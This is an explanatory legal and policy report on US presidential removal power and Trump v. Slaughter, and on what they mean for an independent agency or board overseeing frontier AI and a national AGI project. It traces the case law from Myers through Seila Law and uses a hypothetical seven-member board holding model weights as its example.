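# Presidential removal power and the independence of agencies overseeing frontier AI

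## Independent agencies and the proposal to put frontier AI under one

Removal power is the President's power to dismiss officials of the US executive branch. For most of the last century, Congress restricted this power for certain bodies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Their members served fixed terms, and a President could dismiss them only for reasons named in a statute. This restriction is called for-cause protection. Most other senior officials are subject to at-will removal, so the President may dismiss them for any reason or none. An independent agency is a federal body whose leaders had for-cause protection or were universally treated as having it.

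Since 2023, senators, scholars and company executives have proposed an independent agency to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Others want the federal government to build these models itself. Any plan to give either effort some independence from the White House must now account for *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court held on June 29, 2026 that the President may fire the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

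### Officers and independent agencies

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in "a President of the United States of America". The outer limits of that power are unsettled, but it includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases inside an agency and suing for the United States. The Take Care Clause also requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Supporters of strong presidential control argue from this duty that a President who is responsible for the execution of the laws must be able to command the people who execute them. Opponents reply that those laws include the ones that protect officials from dismissal.

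The Appointments Clause, also in Article II, governs how officers are appointed. A principal officer, such as a Cabinet secretary or an FTC commissioner, has no superior but the President, who appoints them with the Senate's consent. An inferior officer works under another officer who ranks below the President, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department make the appointment. Apart from impeachment by Congress, the Constitution provides no way to remove an officer, so the long dispute over removal has been about what to infer from clauses on other subjects.

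Congress created the first modern independent agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, and dozens followed. Their designs vary, but they are usually led by several members, so a decision requires debate and a majority vote. Members usually serve fixed terms that end in different years, which keeps experienced people in place and stops a new President from filling every seat at once. Many statutes also limit how many members may come from one party. At the FTC, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to the same party. Members from the minority party cannot win a party-line vote, but they can see the agency's papers and publish dissents.

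The fourth part is for-cause protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) gives the usual wording of the permitted grounds for removal as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not include policy disagreement. The other features depend heavily on this one, since a seven-year term gives a commissioner little security if the President can dismiss them in the first week, and a President who can dismiss the minority members can leave their seats empty.

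### An independent regulator for AI

The best-known plan for applying this model to AI came in September 2023 from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who then led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law (Inside Privacy, 2023). The first of the five headings in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) is a licensing regime under an "independent oversight body". Companies would have to register with this body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example was GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would track AI's effects on employment and the wider economy.

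Three months before the senators' proposal, the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. Industry leaders also repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year, according to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026).

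The framework leaves unclear what it meant by "independent." The outline does not specify the number of members, the length of their terms or the rules for dismissing them. The only safeguard attached to the body's staff is a demand for strict conflict-of-interest rules, to prevent capture by the industry and a revolving door between regulator and regulated. These rules concern independence from companies, and a regulator that was fully independent in that sense could still take orders from the White House.

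The case for independence from the President has grown stronger since. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, points out that frontier AI may end up concentrated in a few firms with enormous market value and large government contracts. An administration would then have strong reasons to reward some of them and punish others. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals everywhere from its two newest models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw both models. Anthropic says the order did not explain the security concern. There may have been a good reason for the order, but outsiders could not tell without a published standard or disclosed evidence.

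One objection to protecting AI regulators from removal is that electoral accountability requires elected officials to oversee regulators in some way, as Wilf-Townsend accepts, and it seems odd to put decisions about such an important technology beyond voters' reach. Another is that protection from removal never worked very well. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Freedman argues that protected commissioners still faced risks for defying a President and rewards for complying. Freedman runs a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems, so the conclusion suits him. His observation is fair, but it doesn't show that protection was worthless, because a commissioner hoping for a better job could still choose to defy the President, which a commissioner who has already been replaced cannot do.

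Blumenthal and Hawley later turned to an ordinary department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and would penalize those that refuse, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The Department of Energy, whose Secretary the President can dismiss at will, would be responsible for producing evidence for future regulation.

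### Calls for a national AGI project

Under licensing, private companies build the models. Other proposals would have the government build them, or direct the companies that do. The goal of these proposals is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. A government-run or government-directed effort to build AGI is called an AGI project.

The most influential statement of the idea is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that some form of government project would follow. He argued that a startup could not protect AGI from foreign spies. He also argued for government control on the grounds that something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction needed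 a sound chain of command, which in the American system ends with the President.

That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the same comparison. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission's concern was reaching AGI before China. Axios (2025) reported that two commissioners were still explaining the plan the following February, when neither the new administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much.

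By 2026 the discussion had moved from essays to the White House, though it was now more often about government ownership. In March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project (quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). In June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared Trump's remark with a bill Senator Bernie Sanders had announced days earlier. The bill would take half the stock of the largest AI firms as a tax and put the shares in a public fund with voting rights and board seats. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power.

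Others went further than either politician and called for nationalization. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), who is not the senator, did so in August in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. In October, Ackerman (2026) likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Critics of the nuclear comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that it is leading AI policy in the wrong direction.

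Public ownership alone does little to determine who controls an AI developer. If a government owns half of the company, someone still has to vote the government's shares, and that person answers to someone else.

### What the government runs today

The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its aim is narrower than AGI. The Department of Energy is to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers in one platform, use it to train scientific models, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. A year later, the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) listed 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from outside partners, and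 a first supercomputer.

The Secretary of Energy carries out the Genesis Mission and may name a senior political appointee to run it day to day. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) is an interview with Under Secretary Darío Gil, who is now in charge. The President's science adviser provides "general leadership", and the Secretary reports to the President once a year through that adviser and the White House budget office. Everyone in this chain serves at the President's pleasure, and it includes no board. If Genesis grew into an AGI project without a change of structure, it would have no independence from the President to dispute.

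The government also tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The center evaluates what models can do and develops ways to measure their risks. It cannot license or block a model, and its leaders, as Freedman notes, answer to the Commerce Secretary. In 2026 the administration began to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses the older abbreviation below.

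In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). In July its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the parent institute took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October Reuters relayed an account of a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). According to the same account, Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the center.

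In November the Associated Press found that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the story and called the center an "independent division" of the department, which overstates its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same report, adds that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. None of these accounts involves the President firing anyone, but control of an office inside a department, with no leader protected from removal, can also shift through a change in whom it reports to.

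Some testing now happens elsewhere. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may volunteer advanced models for government review for up to 30 days before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The administration finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

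### The example board

Suppose, then, that Congress wants an AGI project and does not want the President to command it. It passes a statute creating a board of seven members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. They serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Call this the example board. It has four powers:

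1. It runs the training of the project's models and holds the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever has a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.
2. It decides who may use the models, the armed forces included.
3. It licenses private developers of frontier AI.
4. It tests models and reports on them.

The licensing power is close to what Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, and the testing power covers the work CAISI does now, but under leaders protected from removal. Training the models and holding the weights would be the core of any Manhattan Project for AGI. The power over use has the least precedent. Companies now decide who gets their models, unless an official such as Lutnick intervenes.

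The seven seats and 14-year terms come from the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, whose removal protection the Supreme Court preserved in *Trump v. Cook* on the day it decided *Slaughter*. The removal clause comes from the FTC, whose commissioners lost their removal protection in *Slaughter*. One term expires every two years, so barring deaths and early resignations, a President fills two seats in a four-year term and reaches a majority of four only late in a second. All seven members are principal officers. The manager of the computing site, who works under them and could physically copy the weights, would be an inferior officer or an ordinary employee.

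Suppose a President orders the board to give the armed forces a copy of the weights for an operation that the members think reckless, and five of the seven vote against it. The statute leaves the decision to the board, and disagreeing with the President is not a ground for dismissal. Could the board refuse the order?

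## The unitary executive theory and the removal cases up to Seila Law

Supporters of the unitary executive theory read Article II as giving all executive power to the President, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. A President who held this view could dismiss the five board members who voted no, whatever grounds the statute requires, and leave the decision to the two who voted yes.

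Chief Justice John Roberts based his majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on the unitary executive theory. Members of the First Congress had argued over the theory in 1789, and for most of the twentieth century the Supreme Court accepted only parts of it.

### The theory and its weaker versions

The argument has three premises:

1. Article II gives all executive power to one person, the President.
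2. Officials in the executive branch exercise the President's power and have none of their own.
3. The President controls these officials only if he can dismiss them at will.

If all three are true, for-cause protection takes away power that the Constitution gave to the President, which Congress cannot do by statute. In its strong form, the theory therefore allows no limits on removing people who exercise executive power.

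Weaker versions accept some of this. Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC commissioner whom President Trump fired in March 2025, conceded that Article II gives the President a power of removal by default, but argued that Congress could restrict it on reasonable grounds. Justice Elena Kagan (2020), in *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, would let Congress protect officials from removal as long as the protection does not impede the President's own constitutional duties. Her clearest example of officials Congress could not protect is the President's close military and diplomatic advisers. The narrowest rule bars Congress only from giving itself a role in dismissals.

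The example board passes that narrowest rule, since neither house of Congress votes on removing its members. It would have a harder time passing Kagan's test because of its power to decide whether the armed forces may use a model. Licensing developers and testing models are jobs that Congress would create by statute, much like the FTC's, but decisions about military use are much closer to the President's own role as commander in chief. A judge could reject the unitary executive theory and still conclude that Congress may not restrict the removal of officials who make those decisions.

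### One President and many officers

The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 never discussed the removal of officers, but nobody disputes that they wanted a single President. Almost every state then had a weak governor who could act only with the consent of a council. Edmund Randolph called a one-person executive "the foetus of monarchy", but the delegates chose one anyway. Alexander Hamilton defended the choice in Federalist 70, a newspaper essay written to win support for the Constitution. He argued that when several people share executive power, they can blame one another until the public no longer knows whom to punish. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepts in her *Slaughter* dissent that there is only one President. But having a single President does not rule out limits on that President's power to remove officers.

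The claim that officials have no power of their own rests largely on Federalist 72, where Hamilton called the people who manage the details of government the President's "assistants or deputies" and said they should be "subject to his superintendence". But Congress creates each office, defines its powers and sets its term. Kagan points out that the first Congress treated departments differently. It left the organization of Foreign Affairs and War to the President, but listed every office in the Treasury along with its functions. In 1795 Congress made the decisions of the Comptroller of the Treasury on public accounts "final and conclusive", and Thomas Jefferson, as President, wrote that he had no right to interfere with the Comptroller's work. This is good evidence that an official could hold a power the President did not share, but weaker evidence for job protection, because no statute stopped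 Jefferson from firing the Comptroller.

Most of the dispute is about whether control requires at-will removal. Roberts argues that in the eighteenth century the power to appoint normally carried the power to remove. That doesn't show that the President can remove principal officers alone, because he appoints them only with the Senate's consent. In Federalist 77, Hamilton drew the natural conclusion that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts replies that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the President's executive power. But Joseph Story and James Kent, two leading legal writers of the following decades, both took Hamilton to mean removal.

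Madison wrote in Federalist 39 that the tenure of ministerial offices would be "a subject of legal regulation". Roberts thinks Madison meant only that Congress could set the length of a term, which the President could still cut short. Sotomayor thinks the remark covers removal as well. The essay has too little on the point to settle much, but it makes it harder to claim that the founders all took at-will removal for granted.

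English law does not support the strong form of the theory either. According to the law professor Jed Shugerman, whose work Sotomayor cites, the Crown could not remove many high officeholders, including some department heads. Even Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash, whose *The Executive Power of Removal* (2023) Roberts relies on, acknowledge that Parliament could override by statute the usual rule that officers served at the Crown's pleasure. Christine Chabot, another legal scholar on Sotomayor's side, argued in 2022 that the framers never meant to give the President all the royal powers. If Parliament could limit a king's removal power, supporters of the theory need evidence that Americans gave their President more, and they find it in the debates of 1789.

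### The debate of 1789

In the summer of 1789, Congress created the first executive departments and had to decide how their heads could be removed. Some members thought removal required the consent of the Senate, which helped to appoint these officers. Others thought the Constitution let Congress decide who should have the power. Madison and his allies argued that removal was part of the executive power, which Congress had "no right to diminish or modify". A few members held that officers could be removed only by impeachment.

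The draft bill for the Department of Foreign Affairs described its secretary as "removable by the President". Madison's side first defended these words and then persuaded the House to delete them, because they might suggest that Congress was granting the power. The House replaced them with a clause about who would keep the department's papers whenever the President removed the secretary. The Senate agreed, and Congress did much the same for the War and Treasury departments.

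Roberts regards this "Decision of 1789" as a victory for Madison's whole position. He reasons that if the President can dismiss officers without a grant from Congress, the power comes from the Constitution, and Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the pardon power. Bamzai and Prakash also conclude that the statutes implicitly endorsed a constitutional removal power.

Sotomayor answers that the House decided the smaller question of whether the President needed the Senate's consent. No version of the bill limited the grounds for removal, so no one voted on such a limit. Shugerman, in *The Indecisions of 1789* (2023), emphasizes that Madison's allies reversed course during the debate. Even Prakash, who otherwise supports a strong presidency, wrote in 2006 that the Decision did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify the President's removal power.

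Later politicians still treated the question as open. Senator Daniel Webster said in 1835 that Congress could reverse the Decision of 1789 and could restrict the removal even of the Attorney General, though he thought such a law unwise. By 1850 he was telling the Senate that the President held the power independently of Congress. Each side in *Slaughter* quotes the Webster statement that supports its position. The votes of 1789 are good evidence against giving the Senate a veto over dismissals, but weak evidence that Congress may not require the President to have a reason for them.

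### Early boards

The founders also created boards, which are the closest early parallels to the example board. In 1790 Congress set up the Sinking Fund Commission to stabilize the national debt. Its five members were three Cabinet officers, the Vice President and the Chief Justice. The Chief Justice also sat on the board Congress created for the Mint in 1792. Sotomayor, citing Chabot's research on the Sinking Fund, considers that commission at least semi-independent because the President could not dismiss the Chief Justice or the Vice President.

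Roberts borrows his reply from Bamzai and Prakash, who argue that the President could have removed the Vice President or the Chief Justice from the Sinking Fund Commission while leaving him in his main job. Sotomayor knows of no President who tried. Removing the Chief Justice would have left his seat empty, since the President could not have appointed a second Chief Justice to fill it. But three of the commission's five members were Cabinet officers whom the President could fire at any time, so it is a poor precedent for a board on which all seven members have protection.

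A better precedent may be the three commissioners who settled the accounts between the states and the federal government after the Revolutionary War. Their decisions were final, they had a fixed term, and the statute did not mention removal. Jane Manners and Lev Menand, whom Sotomayor also cites, argue that a fixed term was then widely understood to rule out earlier dismissal. An 1820 law gives their argument some support. It set four-year terms for many officials "but" made them removable at pleasure, which suggests that a four-year term alone would have protected them.

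In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall also treated a justice of the peace with a five-year term as safe from dismissal by the President. Roberts answers that this justice exercised judicial power in the District of Columbia, not executive power. He does not accept that the debt commissioners were protected either, because their statute did not limit the President's power to remove them.

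### Whom voters can blame

Supporters of the theory also argue that it keeps the executive accountable to voters. If the President can dismiss everyone who exercises executive power, he is responsible for everything they do, and voters who dislike the results know whom to vote out. Madison described a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers to the President, and from the President to the community. On this view, a commissioner who is legally protected from removal breaks the chain. If the five members of the example board refuse the President's order and soldiers die as a result, voters can neither remove the five nor fairly blame the President.

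Roberts adds that an agency cut off from the President is still subject to politics, because it tends to come more under Congress's influence. He quotes a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a professor, made the same point.

Sotomayor disputes how much accountability the President loses. He often names an agency's chair, influences its budget, and can still dismiss members who neglect their duties. The FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next while its commissioners had full protection from removal. She also worries about how fear of dismissal affects officials. Story warned in 1833 that an unchecked removal power could turn them into "mere tools and creatures" of the President.

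Other critics worry more about how much power the President gains. The law professor Peter Shane, in *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism*, writes that placing vast administrative control in a single person would have been a counterintuitive way for the founders to protect liberty. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, shares some of this concern. He imagines a business out of favor with the White House that might survive an investigation by one agency, but then a second could outlaw one of its trade practices and a third could bring a case before its own judges. He fears that if one person directs all three agencies, a company may be unable to resist the combined pressure. Gorsuch still thinks the President must control executive officials, and he wants the courts to stop Congress from giving agencies so much power to make laws and decide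 cases.

Elections are also a blunt check. Voters get one choice every four years, on everything at once, and a second-term President cannot run again. The accountability argument is most convincing for decisions the public can see, such as a new rule on mergers. It is less convincing for an order to hand over model weights for a secret operation, because voters cannot punish a President for something they never learn about.

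### From Myers to Free Enterprise Fund

The modern case law begins with *Myers v. United States* (1926). A statute of 1876 required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster. President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his lost pay. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, reasoned that because no one can execute the laws alone, a President must be able to choose the people who act for him and remove those for whom he can no longer be responsible. Taft relied heavily on the debate of 1789. The Court could have struck down the statute solely because it gave the Senate a share in removal, but Taft's reasoning would also rule out for-cause protection. Lawyers still disagree about whether *Myers* stands for its narrow result or its broad reasoning.

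The Court chose the narrow result nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to replace William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who had once called the agency "an instrument of oppression", with someone of his own choosing. Humphrey refused to resign, so Roosevelt fired him without giving any of the reasons that the statute required. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. All nine Justices sided with the executor.

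Justice George Sutherland accepted that the President could dismiss "purely executive" officers, such as postmasters, at will. He placed the FTC in a different category because its work was "quasi-legislative" when it filled in the details of a statute or reported to Congress, and "quasi-judicial" when it decided cases or advised courts. Sutherland also argued that people who hold their jobs at someone's pleasure cannot be expected to stay independent of that person.

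The decision's practical point has held up better than its categories. Sotomayor notes that the FTC of 1935 could investigate companies, make rules and bring enforcement actions. Most lawyers would now call at least some of those powers executive. But Congress relied on the decision. Within weeks, the House added removal protection to the bill for the National Labor Relations Board, and dozens of agencies followed before the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in 2026.

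*Wiener v. United States* (1958) extended the protection to a body whose statute did not mention removal. The three-member War Claims Commission decided compensation claims from people imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. President Dwight Eisenhower dismissed one member, Myron Wiener, because he wanted members of his own choosing. A unanimous Court held that he had no power to do so. It reasoned that the commissioners worked like judges and that Congress must have wanted them to decide claims without fear of the President. Roberts gives the case little weight because the commission only decided claims and the Court's constitutional reasoning took one paragraph.

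By the 1980s the Court was reading *Myers* as a limit on Congress's own role in removing officers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that Congress may not keep for itself the power to remove an officer who executes the laws, except through impeachment. Under this reading, limits on the President's reasons for removal were a separate question.

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) was a hard test of that reading because the official in the case was a prosecutor. A special court had appointed Alexia Morrison as an independent counsel to investigate possible crimes by senior officials, and the Attorney General could dismiss her only for good cause. Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official under investigation, argued that this arrangement was unconstitutional. The Court disagreed by seven votes to one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that prosecution is an executive function. He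 asked whether the protection would "impede the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty", rather than whether the work was quasi-legislative or quasi-judicial. He concluded that it would not, since Morrison was an inferior officer with a limited task and no power to make policy. Justice Antonin Scalia alone dissented, and his opinion became a standard text for supporters of the unitary executive theory.

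Congress's power to restrict removal peaked with *Morrison*, and the Court began to narrow it in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). The accounting board oversees the auditors of public companies. Members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove the board's members only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the President could remove the SEC's members only for cause. The President therefore could not decide whether a board member's misconduct justified dismissal, or fire the commissioners for deciding that question badly. Roberts, writing for five Justices, held that two layers of protection were unconstitutional. The Court struck out the accounting board's protection and left the SEC's in place.

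This decision matters for the manager of the example board's computing site. If Congress made the manager an officer and, to keep the weights safe, allowed the board to dismiss him only for neglect or misconduct, he would have the same double protection that the Court rejected in 2010, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law.

### The single director in Seila Law

The Supreme Court went much further in *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020). The CFPB grew out of a 2007 proposal by Elizabeth Warren, then a professor, for a regulator of mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Warren and the Obama administration both wanted a traditional multimember commission, but when Congress created the agency in 2010, it put a single director in charge, with a five-year term and the usual for-cause protection against removal.

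The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administered 19 consumer protection laws, wrote binding rules, decided cases within the agency and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. By 2020 the agency had recovered more than $11 billion for consumers. It drew its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress.

The case began in 2017, without any firing, when the agency demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that offered legal help to people in debt. The firm refused, arguing that an official whom the President could not fire at will had no right to make the demand. Two lower courts rejected the argument. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Justice Department had come to agree with the firm that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, so the Justices appointed an outside lawyer, Paul Clement,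 to defend it. Similarly, a company denied a license by the example board could challenge the members' protection in court, even if the President had never tried to dismiss them, and the administration might decline to defend the statute.

Five Justices ruled for the firm. Roberts wrote that the President has a general power to remove officials who exercise executive power, and that the Court had recognized only two exceptions. One, from *Humphrey's Executor*, covered multimember expert bodies that "do not wield substantial executive power". The other, from *Morrison* and *United States v. Perkins* (1886), covered inferior officers with limited duties and no role in making policy. In *Perkins*, the Court had upheld protection from removal for a naval cadet-engineer.

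The CFPB's director fit neither exception to the president's removal power, because she was a principal officer and led the agency alone. Roberts described the FTC of 1935 as a group of experts with members from both parties and staggered terms, and he accepted Sutherland's view that it had exercised no executive power. The CFPB's director, by contrast, made binding rules and sued private companies.

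Roberts gave two reasons for refusing to create a third exception. The first was the lack of precedent. The agency's defenders could find only four other officials who had led an agency alone with similar protection, and one of those, the Comptroller of the Currency, had it for just a year during the Civil War. The second was the structure of the Constitution, which divides power almost everywhere, including between the two chambers of Congress and among their many members. The Presidency is the great exception, and the founders balanced it by making the President face the voters. The director also held great power alone, but she was not elected and no elected official could control her.

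Her term made this worse, in Roberts's view, because some Presidents might never get to appoint a director. Her agency's funding also made it worse, because it came from outside the annual budget, which a President can usually use to influence an agency. The example board would do better on appointments, since its staggered terms let every President who serves a full term appoint some members.

Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, denied that the general rule existed. She read the earlier cases as testing whether a protection kept the President from doing his constitutional job, a test the ordinary for-cause standard had always passed. She argued that very little in *Morrison* depended on the counsel's being an inferior officer, and that nothing in *Humphrey's Executor* depended on the number of commissioners. She also considered the CFPB's powers ordinary, since most of them came from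 other independent agencies. The SEC had brought 862 enforcement actions in the previous year, while the CFPB had 19 pending.

Justice Kagan's sharpest objection was that a single director threatens the President's control less than a commission does, not more, as the majority believed. A President can more easily watch, persuade and blame one person than five. Congress had often chosen commissions because they are harder for a President to control, and a 1977 Senate report described multiple members as "a buffer against Presidential control".

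Roberts has no good answer to this objection. His argument about concentrated power concerns the danger that a lone official poses to the public, not the President's control. A board does reduce that danger, because its members have to persuade one another, but it can also be harder for the President to control. A judge who cares mainly about the President's control has little reason to uphold removal protections for commissions, and in 2026 the majority did not uphold them for the FTC.

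After Seila Law in 2020, the example board's protection from removal would already have been in doubt. Its seven members and staggered terms resemble the FTC's, but its statute does not require party balance, which Roberts listed among the features of the commission whose members could be protected. The board would also license private companies, and Roberts treated the power to make binding rules for private parties as a sign of executive power.

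### Striking the protection and keeping the agency

After finding the CFPB's leadership structure unconstitutional, the Court severed the removal clause rather than closing the agency and leaving Congress to start again. Severing meant striking that clause from the statute and leaving the rest in force. The director kept her job and all her powers, but the President could now dismiss her at will.

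Seven Justices supported this result, although they disagreed about the rest of the case. Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh joined Roberts on this point, as did the four dissenters, but Justices Clarence Thomas and Gorsuch did not (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Roberts reasoned that the statute itself said the rest should survive if a court struck down any part of it, and that the agency could function fully without the protection (Faegre Drinker, 2020). He also suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the CFPB into a commission with several members, an option he ruled out six years later.

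Severing may be the most important part of the case for anyone designing an AGI project. Congress might give the example board the weights, and a say over their military use, only because its members would be independent of the President. If a court later struck out the protection and kept the rest, the board would still hold the weights and decide who could use them, but the President could fire any member who disagreed with him. Congress would have gathered the most powerful AI systems in one place and lost the safeguard that made this seem acceptable. In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch asks whether Congress would have given existing agencies so much power if it had known that the President would control them.

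*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) confirmed the rule about single directors and showed how little a winning challenger may gain. The Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market. Their shareholders sued over a deal that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury, and argued that the agency director's protection from removal was unconstitutional. The Court agreed that it was, even though the agency mainly regulated companies with government backing and had narrower powers than the CFPB.

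But the Justices refused to treat the deal as void. The directors had held office lawfully, so the shareholders would need to show that the removal protection had harmed them, for example because the President had wanted to fire a director and believed that he could not. A developer that lost its license from the example board would face the same burden, so proving that the members' protection was unconstitutional might not be enough to get the license back.

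## Trump v. Slaughter and which powers of an AI board it reaches

After *Seila Law* and *Collins*, Congress could protect an agency's leaders from removal only if a multi-member commission ran the agency. In 2025 President Trump began dismissing members of these commissions too, and one of the resulting lawsuits led the Supreme Court to end that exception.

### The dismissals of 2025

By July 2026 Trump had dismissed dozens of officials whom statutes protected from removal, and members of at least eight agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration argued that the protections were unconstitutional and that the President could remove commissioners at will, as with other senior officials. For the most part it did not cite neglect or misconduct.

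Two of the early cases involved members of boards that mainly decide disputes. Gwynne Wilcox sat on the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which hears complaints about unfair labor practices and oversees union elections. Cathy Harris sat on the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals against the agencies they work for. *Wiener* had given members of such boards perhaps the best claim to protection from removal. But both boards also make rules and litigate in federal court, as the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out. A district judge reinstated Wilcox, and the Supreme Court suspended the order because it thought the government was likely to show that the NLRB exercises "considerable executive power".

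The Justices also let Trump dismiss members of the MSPB and the Consumer Product Safety Commission while those cases continued, the ABA Journal reported. On December 5, 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the removal protections at the NLRB and the MSPB were invalid. Two Trump appointees formed the majority on the three-judge panel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025).

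Trump also fired the two Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a body with much less power, leaving one Republican. Congress created the board after the terrorist attacks of 2001 as a check on the government's security measures. Judge Reggie Walton found the firings illegal, but in July an appeals court let them stand for the time being (The Washington Times, 2025). The appeals court later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

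Trump could have gained control of the FTC without firing anyone. On the first day of his second term, he named a new chair from among the sitting commissioners, as the statute allows. The old chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, which left two Democrats and two Republicans, and Trump sent the Senate a nominee for the empty seat. In March 2025, before the Senate had acted, he fired both Democrats, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had first nominated in 2018.

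Trump told the two commissioners that their continued service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities and cited his authority under Article II. He did not claim any of the statute's grounds for removal, so the courts could not avoid the constitutional question by deciding that Slaughter had done her job badly.

Bedoya later resigned, so the case continued with Slaughter alone. She won in the district court in July 2025. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling because *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) concerned the same agency and the same clause. In September the Supreme Court suspended the ruling and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. At the argument in December, Roberts called *Humphrey's Executor* a "dried husk".

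### What counts as executive power

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Roberts, using a phrase from *Myers*, wrote that officials within the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will. Officials fall within that control if they exercise executive power. Having several members, a balance between the parties or staggered terms does not exempt a commission from this rule.

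Roberts thought the FTC was an easy case because it has three powers that earlier decisions had already called executive. One is the power to make binding rules. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" practices and left the commission to define them. The commission also decides what documents a company must file before buying another, and how websites must check that parents have agreed to the collection of their children's data.

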